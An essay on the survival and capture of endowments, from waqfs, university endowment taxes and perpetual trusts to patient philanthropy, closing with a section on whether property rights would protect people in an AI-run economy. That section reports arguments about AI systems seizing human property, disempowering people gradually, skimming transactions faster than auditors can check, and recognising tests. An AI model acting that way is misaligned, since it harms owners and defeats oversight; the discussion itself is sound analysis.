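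The court has told the parties to finish their written arguments by 31 December 2026 and will next hear the case on 21 January 2027, according to The New Indian Express's *SC to hear pleas challenging Waqf (Amendment) Act's validity* (2026). If it restores the suspended clauses, the state could acquire waqf land one disputed title at a time, as the Ottomans did in Egypt when they demanded documents.

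### The American tax on university endowments

In 2017 Congress imposed a tax of 1.4 percent on the net investment income of the richest private universities. In 2025 it raised the rate to 4 percent for universities with endowments above $750,000 per student, and to 8 percent for those above $2 million per student. Universities with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students are exempt.

Harvard, which has a $68 billion endowment, will pay about $300 million a year in endowment tax, according to *Harvard's $68 Billion Endowment Faces A $300 Million Tax* (Farrington, 2026). That is 0.44 percent of the endowment, far less than a confiscation. But if Harvard paid that share every year for a century and did not cut its spending rate to compensate, the endowment would end up about 36 percent smaller than without the tax.

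Supporters of the tax think that rich universities hoard money. The College Fix's *Trump endowment tax pays off for poorer students* (2026) describes a *New York Times* opinion article that argued the tax encourages universities to spend more on students. The thresholds could have this effect. Suppose a university has $20 billion, 9,900 students and $1 billion of taxable income a year. It has just over $2 million per student, so it pays $80 million. If it admits 200 more students, it falls below the $2 million threshold and pays $40 million, which saves it $200,000 a year for each extra student. The richest universities are also still getting richer. *Donald Trump Is Making Harvard and Yale Rich* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, reports that Yale's endowment grew by $11 billion in a year, or 26 percent, to $54.5 billion.

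Opponents reply that the tax takes money donors gave for teaching, research and student aid, and that Congress has not promised to spend it on any of these. They also see the tax as a political attack on a few private universities, since public universities with large endowments do not pay it.

American universities have had strong legal protection against outright seizure since 1819, when the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from taking control of Dartmouth College. The Court held that the college's charter was a contract, which the state could not rewrite without the college's consent. The ruling protected colleges without relying on a ruler's reputation for piety, but it did not guarantee that they would stay free of tax.

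Politicians in both parties have since threatened to tax universities over their conduct. In September 2026 the Trump administration proposed a rule that would end the tax exemption of private colleges that give students benefits because of their race (PBS News, *Trump administration pushes to remove tax exemption for private colleges* (2026)). There is a precedent from 1983, when the Supreme Court let the IRS withdraw the exemption of Bob Jones University, which banned interracial dating. Critics object that a government can use the threat of withdrawing an exemption to control what universities do. In July 2026 Democratic legislators in Connecticut had threatened Yale's exemption if it made a deal with the administration over its admissions (Accounting Today, *Democrats threaten Yale with tax if school makes deal with Trump* (2026)). The federal government could therefore tax Yale for keeping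 policies the administration dislikes, and Connecticut could tax it for agreeing to change them.

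## Saving for future beneficiaries and the odds that they are paid

A university's trustees have to divide its endowment between current students and students who are not yet born. Supporters of the American endowment tax accuse rich universities of hoarding money that today's students could use. Spending more now would leave less for future students, who cannot object.

### How universities decide what to spend

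The economist James Tobin proposed a principle for dividing a university endowment's returns between present and future beneficiaries in "What Is Permanent Endowment Income?" (1974). He called trustees "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present" and thought they should treat all generations equally. An endowment that pays for 100 scholarships this year should be able to pay for 100 in every later year without new gifts, so the trustees can spend only what the investments earn beyond the rise in the university's costs. If the investments return 8 percent and scholarships become 3 percent more expensive, the trustees can spend 5 percent of the endowment's value at the start of the year and must add the other 3 percent to the capital.

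Returns vary too much for trustees to spend them as they come in, so many universities base each year's spending on the endowment's average value over several years. A typical rule is:

S(t) = 5% × [V(t−1) + V(t−2) + V(t−3)] ÷ 3

S(t) is spending in year t, and V(t−1) is the endowment's value at the end of the previous year. The table shows an endowment that was worth $1,000 million at the end of each of three consecutive years and then lost a quarter of its value on the markets. The university withdraws its spending at the end of each year.

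| Year | Average of last three values | Spending | Market return | Value at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000m | $50m | −25% | $700m |
| 2 | $900m | $45m | +10% | $725m |
| 3 | $808m | $40.4m | +10% | $757m |

The endowment shrinks by 30 percent in the first year, but spending falls by about 10 percent in each of the next two years. Without averaging, the university would have to cut its spending from $50 million to $35 million at once. Averaging helps current students and staff but leaves less for later ones, because in the second year the university spends 6.4 percent of what remains.

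Yale, where Tobin taught, has used a smoother rule. It gives 80 percent weight to the previous year's spending, adjusted for inflation, and 20 percent to a fixed share of the endowment's current value. If that share were 5 percent and inflation were 3 percent, the rule would allow spending of $48.2 million in the second year.

### Why save at all?

In "Why Do Universities Have Endowments?" (1990), the legal scholar and economist Henry Hansmann asked why universities save for later generations at all. If incomes keep growing by 2 percent a year, people a century from now will be about seven times richer than people today. Treating the generations equally, as Tobin proposed, would then mean taking money from poorer students to help richer ones. Universities can also help later generations by spending now on research and education, which have lasting benefits.

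One can answer that teaching takes a lot of labour, so it tends to become more expensive as wages rise. A student in 2126 may be much richer than one today and still struggle to pay the fees. This is an argument for some saving, but trustees cannot use it to work out how much.

Hansmann noted that an endowment can also carry a university through a bad decade, protect its reputation and make it less dependent on governments. He doubted that these benefits could explain endowments as large as those of the richest universities, and joked to the *New York Times* in 1998 that a visitor from Mars would take private universities for investment funds that ran schools on the side. He suspected that administrators and professors also saved for their own security and prestige.

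If universities save mainly to protect themselves in bad years, they should draw more heavily on their endowments when those years come. Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, tested this by comparing American doctoral universities' actual payouts with those prescribed by their own stated rules. After losses, the universities paid out less than their rules prescribed, and they did not make a matching increase after gains. In the second year of the table above, for example, the fall in the average has already reduced the payout under the rule to $45 million, but a board that behaved this way might release only $42 million.

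Brown and colleagues call this "endowment hoarding" and found it especially among universities whose endowments were close to their value when the current president took office. A president may not want to leave the endowment smaller than she found it. This supports Hansmann's suspicion about managers, because students do not need less help when the endowment is near that value. A lasting gain would have justified paying out more, just as trustees could say that the risk of a lasting loss justified caution.

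When markets fell, universities with more money in hedge funds, private equity and other hard-to-sell assets made larger cuts to their current faculty and secretaries, according to *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

### Trusts that saved everything

Universities spend part of their returns each year, but some founders have told trustees to spend little or nothing for generations. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797 with about £600,000. He left small sums to his family and ordered his trustees to invest most of the rest until every descendant then alive had died. *Let Us Give To Future*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson that quotes a magazine history of such trusts, reports an expected total of more than £19 million. At 5 percent interest, the fund would have taken about 71 years to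 reach that total.

Thellusson's family contested the will, but the courts upheld it because it kept within the rule against perpetuities. People feared that such rich heirs could buy seats in the House of Commons and that other merchants would copy him. Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800, which generally stopped founders from having income saved for more than 21 years after their deaths. The act did not apply to Thellusson's trust. The dispute lasted until 1859 and involved more than a hundred lawyers, whose fees consumed much of the fortune.

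English law now lets families save income in trust for longer than charities can. The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 removed the separate limit on saving income in new private trusts, which can usually last 125 years, but charitable trusts can generally save their income for only 21 years.

Benjamin Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia were partly a response to a 1785 story by a French author who made fun of American optimism. In the story, a man named Fortunate Richard leaves money to grow for 500 years before it goes to charity. Franklin, who had written *Poor Richard's Almanac*, died in 1790 and left each city £1,000 to grow for 200 years. The cities were to lend the money at interest to married men under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship and had two people to guarantee the loan. After a century they could spend about three-quarters of the fund on public works and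 let the rest grow for another hundred years. Franklin expected each city to have £4,061,000 at the end, or about $18 million at the 1790 exchange rate.

Boston had about $5 million in 1990 and Philadelphia had $2.3 million. Hanson calculates in *Parable of the Multiplier Hole* that, after inflation, the gifts grew 76-fold and 35-fold, or by 2.2 and 1.8 percent a year. These rates understate the investment returns because they leave out the money Franklin meant the cities to spend after the first century. If both cities had taken out three-quarters of their funds at that point, the returns would have been about 2.9 and 2.5 percent a year.

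Most of the gap between the two cities' funds opened in the first hundred years. By the early 1890s Boston had around $390,000 and Philadelphia only about $90,000. Fewer young men served apprenticeships as factories replaced workshops, so both cities had trouble finding borrowers. Boston's managers put much of their money into an investment company, where it earned steady interest. Philadelphia's managers kept more of theirs in loans to tradesmen, some of whom never repaid. This stayed closer to Franklin's plan to help young workers, but left less money to pass on.

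Later American founders were more ambitious. Starting in 1936, the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen put $2.8 million into trusts meant to last 500 or 1,000 years, for beneficiaries that included the Unitarian Church, the state of Pennsylvania and Hartwick College. At 3 percent interest, $2.8 million becomes about $7 trillion in 500 years. In 1977 economists testified in a Pennsylvania court that the trusts would eventually own the world. That would happen only if the trusts kept growing faster than the economy, since a fund that grows at the same rate keeps the same share of total wealth. The courts let the trusts continue but made them pay out their income every year, which removed the danger but also prevented the accumulation Holdeen had intended.

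Even a fund that grows quickly can miss its target. In the 1920s a British banker gave about £500,000 to a fund meant to grow until it could help pay off the whole national debt. By 2022 it was worth around £600 million, about 0.03 percent of a debt of more than £2 trillion. The High Court used cy-près to let the money go towards reducing the debt.

The lumber magnate Wellington Burt, who died in Michigan in 1919, kept most of his fortune from his family until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. She died in 1989, and a dozen descendants shared the money in 2011. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, estimated in the comments on *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the estate had shrunk from about $400 million in modern money to $100 million, or by 1.5 percent a year. No state seized it, and the trustees paid out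 little before 2011. At 3 percent a year after inflation, $400 million would have grown to about $6 billion. The fortune's value in 1919 can't be known precisely, but the $400 million estimate would have to be many times too high for the trustees to look successful.

### What waiting is worth if the fund may not survive

Tobin took it that a university's trustees assume it to be immortal. A more cautious trustee would allow for the hazard rate, which is the chance in a given year that an endowment is lost, given that it has survived so far. For a fund that spends nothing, earns a yearly return of r and has a hazard rate of h, the expected value after t years is the original gift multiplied by:

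[(1 + r)(1 − h)]^t

At a return of 3 percent after inflation and a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, a fund has about a 13 percent chance of lasting 200 years (0.99^200). A gift of $1,000 will then be worth about $369,000 if the fund has survived and nothing if it has failed, so its expected value is about $49,000, or 49 times the original gift. After 69 years the fund is already more likely to have failed than to have survived, although its expected value has nearly quadrupled.

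A founder who cares only about the average should accept this bet, but one who has promised a hospital to a town should worry much more about the 87 percent chance that the town gets nothing. An endowment that pays out its whole 3 percent each year runs the same yearly risk, but it helps someone before it fails. On average it lasts about a century and pays out three times the original gift.

Surviving funds also lose money through high fees, unnecessary jobs and cheap leases. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, a law review essay based on foundations' tax returns, finds that administrative costs relative to grants rise by about 12 percent as soon as a foundation's last living donor dies. A foundation that spent $10 on administration for every $100 of grants would then spend about $11.20. The sudden rise is good evidence that a living donor restrains costs, because a foundation's aging would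 raise them only gradually. But a donor's death can also bring in a large bequest that takes work to manage, so some of the extra cost may be legitimate.

Leakage and purpose drift both reduce the part of the fund that does what the founder wanted. If the yearly leakage is l and the share of the money that still serves the founder's purpose is p, the useful part after t years is:

[(1 + r)(1 − h)(1 − l)]^t × p

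The next table applies this to a gift left for 200 years at 3 percent. The 0.5 percent leakage is illustrative, and the drift figures come from the earlier model of boards that replace themselves every ten years.

| What the calculation includes | Expected multiple of the gift |
|---|---|
| Growth alone | 369 |
| Growth and a hazard rate of 1% | 49 |
| The same, with leakage of 0.5% a year | 18 |
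| The same, if boards later settle at 71% agreement with the founder | 13 |
| The same, if each board instead keeps 90% of the last one's agreement | 2.2 |

In the worst case, the founder can expect $1,000 to provide about $2,200 of useful spending after two centuries, so she might reasonably decide to spend the $1,000 herself. Even leakage too small to show up in an annual audit removes nearly two-thirds of the benefit over this period.

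### The argument over failed endowments

Hanson once argued that people who claim to care about the distant future should invest for it. At 2 percent a year, money grows by a factor of about 10^103 in 12,000 years. Even with only a one in a thousand chance that anybody receives it, the expected return is about 10^100 times the original sum. He concluded that almost nobody really cares about people that far in the future, since almost nobody invests this way.

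Branwen replied by citing an estimate that 99 percent of businesses and other organisations fail within a century. If that held for 120 centuries, the chance of surviving would be 0.01^120, or 10^−240, which is small enough to outweigh Hanson's 10^103. He also pointed out that very few of the tens of thousands of waqfs survive, and that he knew of no surviving endowed temples or hospitals from the Greco-Roman world. Branwen's calculation is more realistic than Hanson's one in a thousand because it applies the risk every century instead of only once.

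Branwen also objected that investors overestimate long-run returns because they study countries whose markets survived. He argued that large fortunes attract people who try to seize them, as the English monasteries did, and that money kept in a fund can't pay for research or save lives now, though those benefits may compound too. He compared the choice between loose and strict instructions to the problem of specifying goals for a powerful artificial intelligence.

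A commenter who defended Hanson said that nobody knows the hazard rate, and that most of the expected value comes from the possibility that it is very low. An investor might think there is a 90 percent chance that the rate is 5 percent a year and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.5 percent. At the average of these rates, 4.55 percent, $1,000 invested at a 3 percent return would have an expected value of $33 after 200 years. But if the rate is 0.5 percent, the expected value is about $136,000, so the 10 percent chance of that rate alone adds about $13,600 to the investor's expected value.

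The mathematics is correct, but it makes the decision depend on a possibility for which there may be little evidence. The commenter suggested a stable world government run by patient immortals, or an automated legal system designed to last. Branwen answered that a future in which the risk rises sharply is even easier to describe, and another reader added that a future isn't likely just because it is easy to describe. The returns are also implausible over 12,000 years. One commenter pointed out that the universe contains fewer than a googol particles, so there could never be a googol dollars' worth of things to buy. This problem does not arise over 200 years, where the case for waiting requires only a 3 percent return and a modest hazard rate.

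The economist Philip Trammell responds to Branwen's comment in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), a paper on when donors should give. He objects that the waqfs' failures were not independent. If the yearly risk of a regional conquest that destroys every waqf is 0.5 percent, a waqf has a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Splitting a billion-dollar waqf into a billion one-dollar waqfs would not change the chance of lasting that long. But someone who later saw that all billion had failed might conclude that each waqf's chance of survival was below one in a billion.

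Branwen replied that correlation between the failures doesn't change the percentage of waqfs that failed and only makes the estimate less certain. That uncertainty matters a great deal here because a few governments ended most of the waqfs, so the record contains perhaps a few dozen independent events rather than tens of thousands. The record is enough to conclude that waqfs were fragile, but not to determine whether a fund's chance of lasting a millennium is one in a hundred or one in a million.

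Correlation also matters to founders, because ten funds in one country may all disappear in the same revolution. If a founder instead spreads the funds across ten countries with independent risks, and each fund has a 0.7 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, the chance that at least one lasts is almost 7 percent. The expected value stays the same, but the founder is less likely to lose everything.

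Trammell also suggested that the founders of failed charities may never have meant them to be permanent. Branwen's argument is stronger here, because waqf law required permanence, medieval donors paid for masses until the Second Coming, and most of the institutions that disappeared had no planned closing date.

They also disagreed about how a fund's size affects its risk. By Branwen's account, Trammell argued that long-lived funds are a bad idea only if their risk grows as they do. The formula partly supports this, since a fund that earns 3 percent keeps growing in expectation as long as its hazard rate is below 2.9 percent. Branwen thinks it very plausible that risk does grow with size. A fund that saves everything may be in particular danger because it becomes rich without supporting anyone who would defend it, whereas waqfs were defended by the clerics who lived on their income.

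### How often endowments are lost

No one has a good estimate of the hazard rate for endowments in general. The available figures measure different things, and they lead to very different conclusions:

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly loss | Chance of lasting 100 years | Expected multiple after 200 years at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders Sandberg's estimate for nations | 0.5% | 61% | 136 |
| The illustration used above | 1% | 37% | 49 |
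| Cash waqfs traced in Bursa | At most 1.6% | At least 19% | About 13 |
| Branwen's figure for organisations | 4.5% | 1% | 0.04 |

At an expected return of 3 percent a year, waiting a century is worthwhile on average if fewer than 95 percent of such funds fail in that time. Branwen's estimate of 99 percent is above that threshold, and the Bursa figure is well below it. But Branwen's estimate covers ordinary businesses, which close because of competition that an endowment does not face. Sandberg's covers nations, and an endowment can fail while its country survives. The Bursa waqfs are the closest match, though their trustees lent to local people under one empire, while the 3 percent return is an assumption about modern investments.

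Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted, makes endowments look safer than they are. If 100 endowments each earned 3 percent a year but 80 failed within a century, the 20 survivors would have grown 19-fold. A historian who studied only those 20 might tell a founder to expect the same. Counting the failures as zero, the average multiple would be 3.8, equal to a return of about 1.3 percent a year. A study of American shares has the same bias because it leaves out the investors who lost everything in Russia after 1917. Branwen thought a realistic return for the twentieth century was nearer 2 percent than the 7 percent people often quote.

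Counting every institution that disappeared as a failure can make endowments look more fragile than they are. A charity may merge with another and its money may still fund the same work, or its trustees may close it on purpose after spending all its money well. Historians also hear more about endowments that ended in court. A good estimate would start with a complete register of endowments founded in some period and follow each one's property, whether or not the institution kept its name.

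### Patient philanthropy

Trammell argues more broadly that a philanthropist who values all generations equally can benefit from other people's impatience. People usually want money sooner rather than later, and many care less about their descendants than about themselves, so borrowers pay interest to investors who are willing to wait. Under standard economic assumptions, he argues, such a philanthropist should invest most of the money in most circumstances. He accepts that people alive today would prefer to receive it now, but wants to do what is best for them and their descendants together.

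Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, replies that the poor could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives them $10 billion and they earn 7 percent a year for a century, they will have $8.68 trillion, the same as if the donor had invested it for them. If they would rather spend it on food or medicine, that is probably because they need those things more. This argument is strong if the donor wants to help people alive now, but weaker if the donor wants to help their great-grandchildren, who will receive only what each generation in between chooses to pass on.

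Bouchard also compares how many lives a donor could save by giving now and by waiting. At $5,500 a life, near the top of current estimates for the best charities, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million people today. If the poorest countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. The comparison depends heavily on these guesses. Waiting would save more lives than giving now if the future cost were below about $4.8 million, but only about 175,000 at $7.5 million a life if the investments returned 5 percent instead of 7. Bouchard also leaves out the chance that the fund fails. A 1 percent risk of failure each year would cut the expected number from 1.2 million to about 420,000.

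Trammell replied to Bouchard that his own argument already allows for a significant yearly risk of confiscation and does not require a donor to wait exactly 100 years. It implies only that, until patient donors supply a large share of the money, there is probably some later time when giving would do more good. That makes his position easier to defend but less useful to a trustee, who still has to recognise the right time.

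In the 1990s about a dozen donors formed the 2492 Club and each put less than $25 into a mutual fund that was to pay Oxfam America in 2492. They hoped it would grow to the equivalent of $26 million, which would require a return of about 2.3 percent a year after inflation. Both the fund and the charity would also have to last 500 years.

Founders Pledge (2020), a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, proposed a fund that could last for centuries but make grants at any time. The charity hoped to profit from other investors' impatience and dislike of risk, and to learn more about which causes do the most good. It also listed dangers: a government might seize the money, the managers' values might change for the worse, or the present might be an unusually important time to give. One reader objected that safe investments have typically returned between −1 and 2 percent after inflation,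 so investors earn little for patience alone, and the rest of the return compensates them for taking risks.

Founders Pledge opened the Patient Philanthropy Fund in October 2021 with $1 million from donors who included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that Trammell had joined the fund's management committee. He expected the fund to do the most good when need suddenly rose or other funding fell. Bouchard thinks that donors and existing foundations can keep money for emergencies without a special fund. Living donors can do this, but few will live long enough to keep the money for a century.

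Bouchard also cites the philosopher David Thorstad's view that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. This is too strong for England, because the 21-year limit applies to saving income, and a fund can also grow through rising share prices. The Patient Philanthropy Fund is a trust within a British charity. Founders Pledge has promised to make the fund a separate charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

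Bill Gates has come to the opposite conclusion about his own foundation. In an interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates makes a bet*, he said it would be "kind of silly" to write goals for somebody to interpret 50 years later. He expects the world to change dramatically, partly because of artificial intelligence, and he expects new rich people to pay for what it needs.

The plan for the patient fund tried to deal with this uncertainty by keeping the fund's purpose very general. Founders Pledge first suggested the objective of providing the greatest benefit to all sentient beings, whenever and wherever they exist. That wording would let trustees adapt to almost any future, but also drift a long way without violating it.

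## Would ownership protect people in an economy run by AI?

Patient investors need a legal system that will still recognise their fund when the time comes to spend it, and so do people who hope to live on capital after AI systems have taken over most of the work.

In that future, AI systems do nearly all paid work, wages fall to almost nothing, and people live on income from shares, land or funds they own. They can't tell whether the AI systems that manage this property are doing so honestly or well. The hope is that legal ownership will be enough to keep the managers paying the owners, and that someone will be able to make them pay if they stop.

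A retired teacher with $200,000 in a fund that earns 3 percent a year after inflation can spend $6,000 a year without reducing the capital. If automation raised the return to 30 percent, she could spend $60,000 a year without knowing how the fund earned it, while a neighbour with no savings would get nothing.

### Who would own what

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider this future in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A workshop with more hammers than workers gains little from another hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. But if robots can use the hammers, extra capital stays useful. Capital's share of income in rich countries, historically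 between 20 and 40 percent, would then approach 100 percent.

What people owned at the start would matter a great deal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population holds about half its wealth in houses, which are little use for making robots or computers. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could produce a figure of about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

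Trammell and Patel doubt that large and small investors would earn the same returns, partly because of evidence from endowments. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns, which rose with the size of the endowment. He thinks this is because large funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. After 50 years, $1 million that earns 12 percent a year will be worth about two and a half times as much as $1 million that earns 10 percent. AI might help small savers pool their money and narrow the gap, but Trammell and Patel expect many of the best investments to remain open only to large private investors.

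They also expect foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that spend slowly, to own a growing share of the world's capital. American foundations generally have to spend 5 percent of their assets a year. With a 30 percent return, a foundation that spent only this minimum would still double in size about every three years.

The endowment figures show that large funds do well while the law protects them, but not that this protection will last. Trammell and Patel mostly take for granted that it will. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says they also assume, without stating it, that people survive, remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly although AI systems outthink them, and keep their property however much of it they have. He agrees that extreme inequality would follow if all of these assumptions held, but he thinks it very unlikely that they all will.

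### The case that property would be safe

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would leave human property alone if they had property of their own. He would let AI systems with stable goals earn wages, make contracts and own things such as land and shares.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal. They use game theory to argue that, under present law, people and AI systems would each do best by disabling the other first, and that contract and property rights could reduce this danger. According to Assadi, their argument relies on AI systems still wanting to hire people. His own argument is meant to work even if people only collect income.

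Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and could easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

He also cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized grain. He told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't explain the whole collapse.

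Assadi considers three ways his argument could fail. The first is that one AI system might become so powerful so quickly that it needed nobody else. He puts the chance of a sudden jump in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, and admits that property rights would do little to help if the jump left a single system in control.

Second, AI systems might cooperate so well that they could rob people without fearing one another. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide information or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. AI systems could share their code, but this wouldn't prove what they intend, because neural networks are too opaque.

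Third, AI systems might agree to respect only each other's property. Assadi thinks they would be more likely to unite against people if people denied them rights, as slaves have sometimes united against free people.

He told Filan that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10 percent if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These rough guesses leave out futures in which people survive but lose much of their property.

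### Filan's objections

Filan doubted that other owners' fear of being robbed next would protect people who produce nothing. Property rights encourage owners to work and invest, so robbing people who do neither might do the economy little harm. AI systems could take property from owners who had become useless and leave everyone else alone.

Assadi answered that most AI systems will become useless too, once better ones replace them. An older system might still have savings at that point. If it had helped establish a rule that others may rob the useless, newer systems could then rob it as it had robbed people. It therefore has a reason to oppose the rule from the start.

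Filan replied that the best AI systems might never become obsolete. He imagined them doing 60 percent of the work and weaker systems doing the rest. Assadi thought the weaker systems might respond to an attack on people by striking, demanding higher wages or threatening to destroy the computers they ran on. But the strongest systems could run copies of themselves on any computers they captured, so they would have more to gain than a human conqueror. Both agreed that nobody knows how well the weaker systems could defend themselves.

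People also kill pigs without worrying that a future AI might follow their example. Assadi said that pigs can't keep their side of a bargain, and that until recently few people had reason to expect beings more powerful than themselves. People, unlike pigs, understand trade. He pointed out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though the man could not understand how Amazon works. But courts and police that Amazon does not control protect the ice cream seller, which weakens the example.

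Assadi has more difficulty with the history of conquest. He accepts that British settlers in Tasmania took everything from the native people and profited from it, but says that the gap in technology was enormous and the two groups had no legal system in common. The Cherokee are a harder case. They had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming and a similar form of government, but President Andrew Jackson's administration removed them from their land anyway. Assadi considers the removal irrational because other tribes stopped trusting American promises. He may be right, but that did not prevent it. He also accepts that Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan to press tribes into giving up most of their land made economic sense. Owners could therefore lose most of their property even if taking all of it would be irrational.

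Filan also worried that one seizure could lead to others. If each of 100 AI systems independently had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing someone's property, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one would do it. The others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police one another.

### How owners could lose without a theft

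Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that people who contribute little except capital can lose their position even if everyone respects their property. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, but within one or two centuries they were minor figures at best.

Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways became more valuable than farmland, and much of the growth went to new firms in which the old owners had no stake. A landlord knew what a field could yield and could charge a farmer nearly all of it in rent, but he could not judge what a factory would earn on the same site. Managers also knew far more about their businesses than investors did. He expects all these problems to be worse when AI systems found and run companies.

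The losses compound. If newcomers capture 1 percent of the owners' share in each round of investment, the original owners will have 37 percent of the total after 100 rounds. Millidge thinks newcomers have probably captured more than half of the value in the past. At 50 percent a round, the original owners would have about 3 percent after five rounds.

A shrinking share need not make people poorer. If the economy grows by 10 percent a year while the human share of it falls by 5 percent a year, after 50 years people will own less than 8 percent of everything, but about nine times as much as at the start. Millidge thinks people might well live in great comfort while losing control of the future. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied that some of the aristocrats became industrialists and profited greatly. But if AI systems outperform people at every task, people could follow that example only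 as investors, and Millidge doubts that investors would capture most of the growth.

He wants people to prevent AI systems from becoming independent populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. Assadi recommends nearly the opposite. Yet both of them, and Mowshowitz, expect that AI systems that own property would end up with most of the world's capital. They disagree about whether people would be safe as a rich minority. Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems might eventually take human property while respecting each other's, just as powerless groups that held a lot of wealth have often had it taken.

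*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why governments might not prevent this. States have provided schools and extended the vote partly because they needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. *Intelligence Curse* likewise warns that powerful people would have an incentive to break the social contract once capital mattered far more than human beings. An owner could still have a valid legal claim, but the courts of a state that no longer needed her might not enforce it.

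Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between losing influence and losing the means to live. The second could happen if, for example, AI companies outbid people for land and energy. If the teacher's income rose tenfold to $60,000 but the things she needed became 20 times as expensive, she could buy only half as much as before.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that people who are no longer needed for production may still be able to do a lot of damage, and that a society could deliberately keep power widely spread. Mowshowitz replies that the human share of military power would also fall towards zero. His objection is strong if AI systems control the weapons and the police, but weaker if people still do.

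Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that ownership would matter much. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that if robots can do every job, everyone can have everything they need. He expects people to keep paying other people for art, companionship and entertainment. He also finds it implausible that such capable AI would stay under human control and obey the property law of 2025.

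Abundance would make supporting everyone cheap, but it would not give the robots' owners a reason to do so. People could earn money by entertaining each other only if some of their customers had another source of income. Mowshowitz notes that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, if people could still enforce it.

### Supervising a manager nobody can follow

None of these writers compares the owners of AI-run capital with the beneficiaries of waqfs or charitable trusts, so applying lessons from one group to the other is an inference. The closest parallel is in supervision. Unlike most beneficiaries, a shareholder can vote and can sell her shares, but neither right helps her much if she can't tell a good manager from a bad one. She may also do no better in court than the Native American account holders in the Cobell case, who had a right to sue but never got a full accounting of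 their money.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. An AI manager might make a million transactions a day and steal in 100 of them. An auditor who checked 50 random transactions a day would take 200 days, on average, to reach a theft. By then the manager would have stolen about 20,000 times, and the auditor might not recognise the theft she was checking.

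In other ways an AI manager could be much easier to supervise than a mutawalli. Developers can test an AI system with a thousand false temptations before it is appointed, and can copy an honest one, neither of which a founder could do with a mutawalli. They can also record everything it does and study its internal workings, although these are still hard to interpret. The tests would prove little if the system could tell them apart from real business.

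Other AI systems could supervise the manager by checking every transaction, which no human auditor could do. The owners would then depend on the supervisor much as waqf beneficiaries depended on the qadi, who owed his post to a ruler. They would need to know who chose the supervisor, who could replace it, and whether it had any reason to protect the manager. Several supervisors from rival developers would probably be harder to corrupt than one.

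*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. Every company action would carry a secure digital certificate, so that a court could trace it to the company and its owners. Such records would have helped in the Cobell case. But Arbel and colleagues expect the company's goals to match those of its senior AI managers, so it might serve its owners badly even if courts could hold it liable for harming others.

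### Would AI managers help themselves?

An AI manager has no relatives to hire, and its developers might also be able to train it to have no self-interest, which no founder could do with a mutawalli. This is probably the best reason to expect less trustee capture from AI managers than from human ones.

Assadi's proposal would give up some of this advantage. He wants AI systems to have wages and property so that they have something to lose, but this would also give them a use for stolen money. Like a mutawalli paid a share of the rents, they would have a reason to keep the system going, but not necessarily to serve its beneficiaries well.

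The company that built the manager might benefit instead. Assadi expects developers to train AI systems to hand over their wages to the developers, to cover the cost of creating the systems. A developer that could do this might also train the manager to favour the developer's own services when spending the owners' money. Each purchase could be at a defensible price, just as a trustee might buy endowment land at the lowest price honest valuers would accept.

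The Bishop Estate's trustees earned commission on interest that the estate's own companies paid to it. AI managers could set up such arrangements much faster and between far more companies. If copies of one AI system acted for both the buyer and the seller, a court would have to decide whether the manager was dealing with itself.

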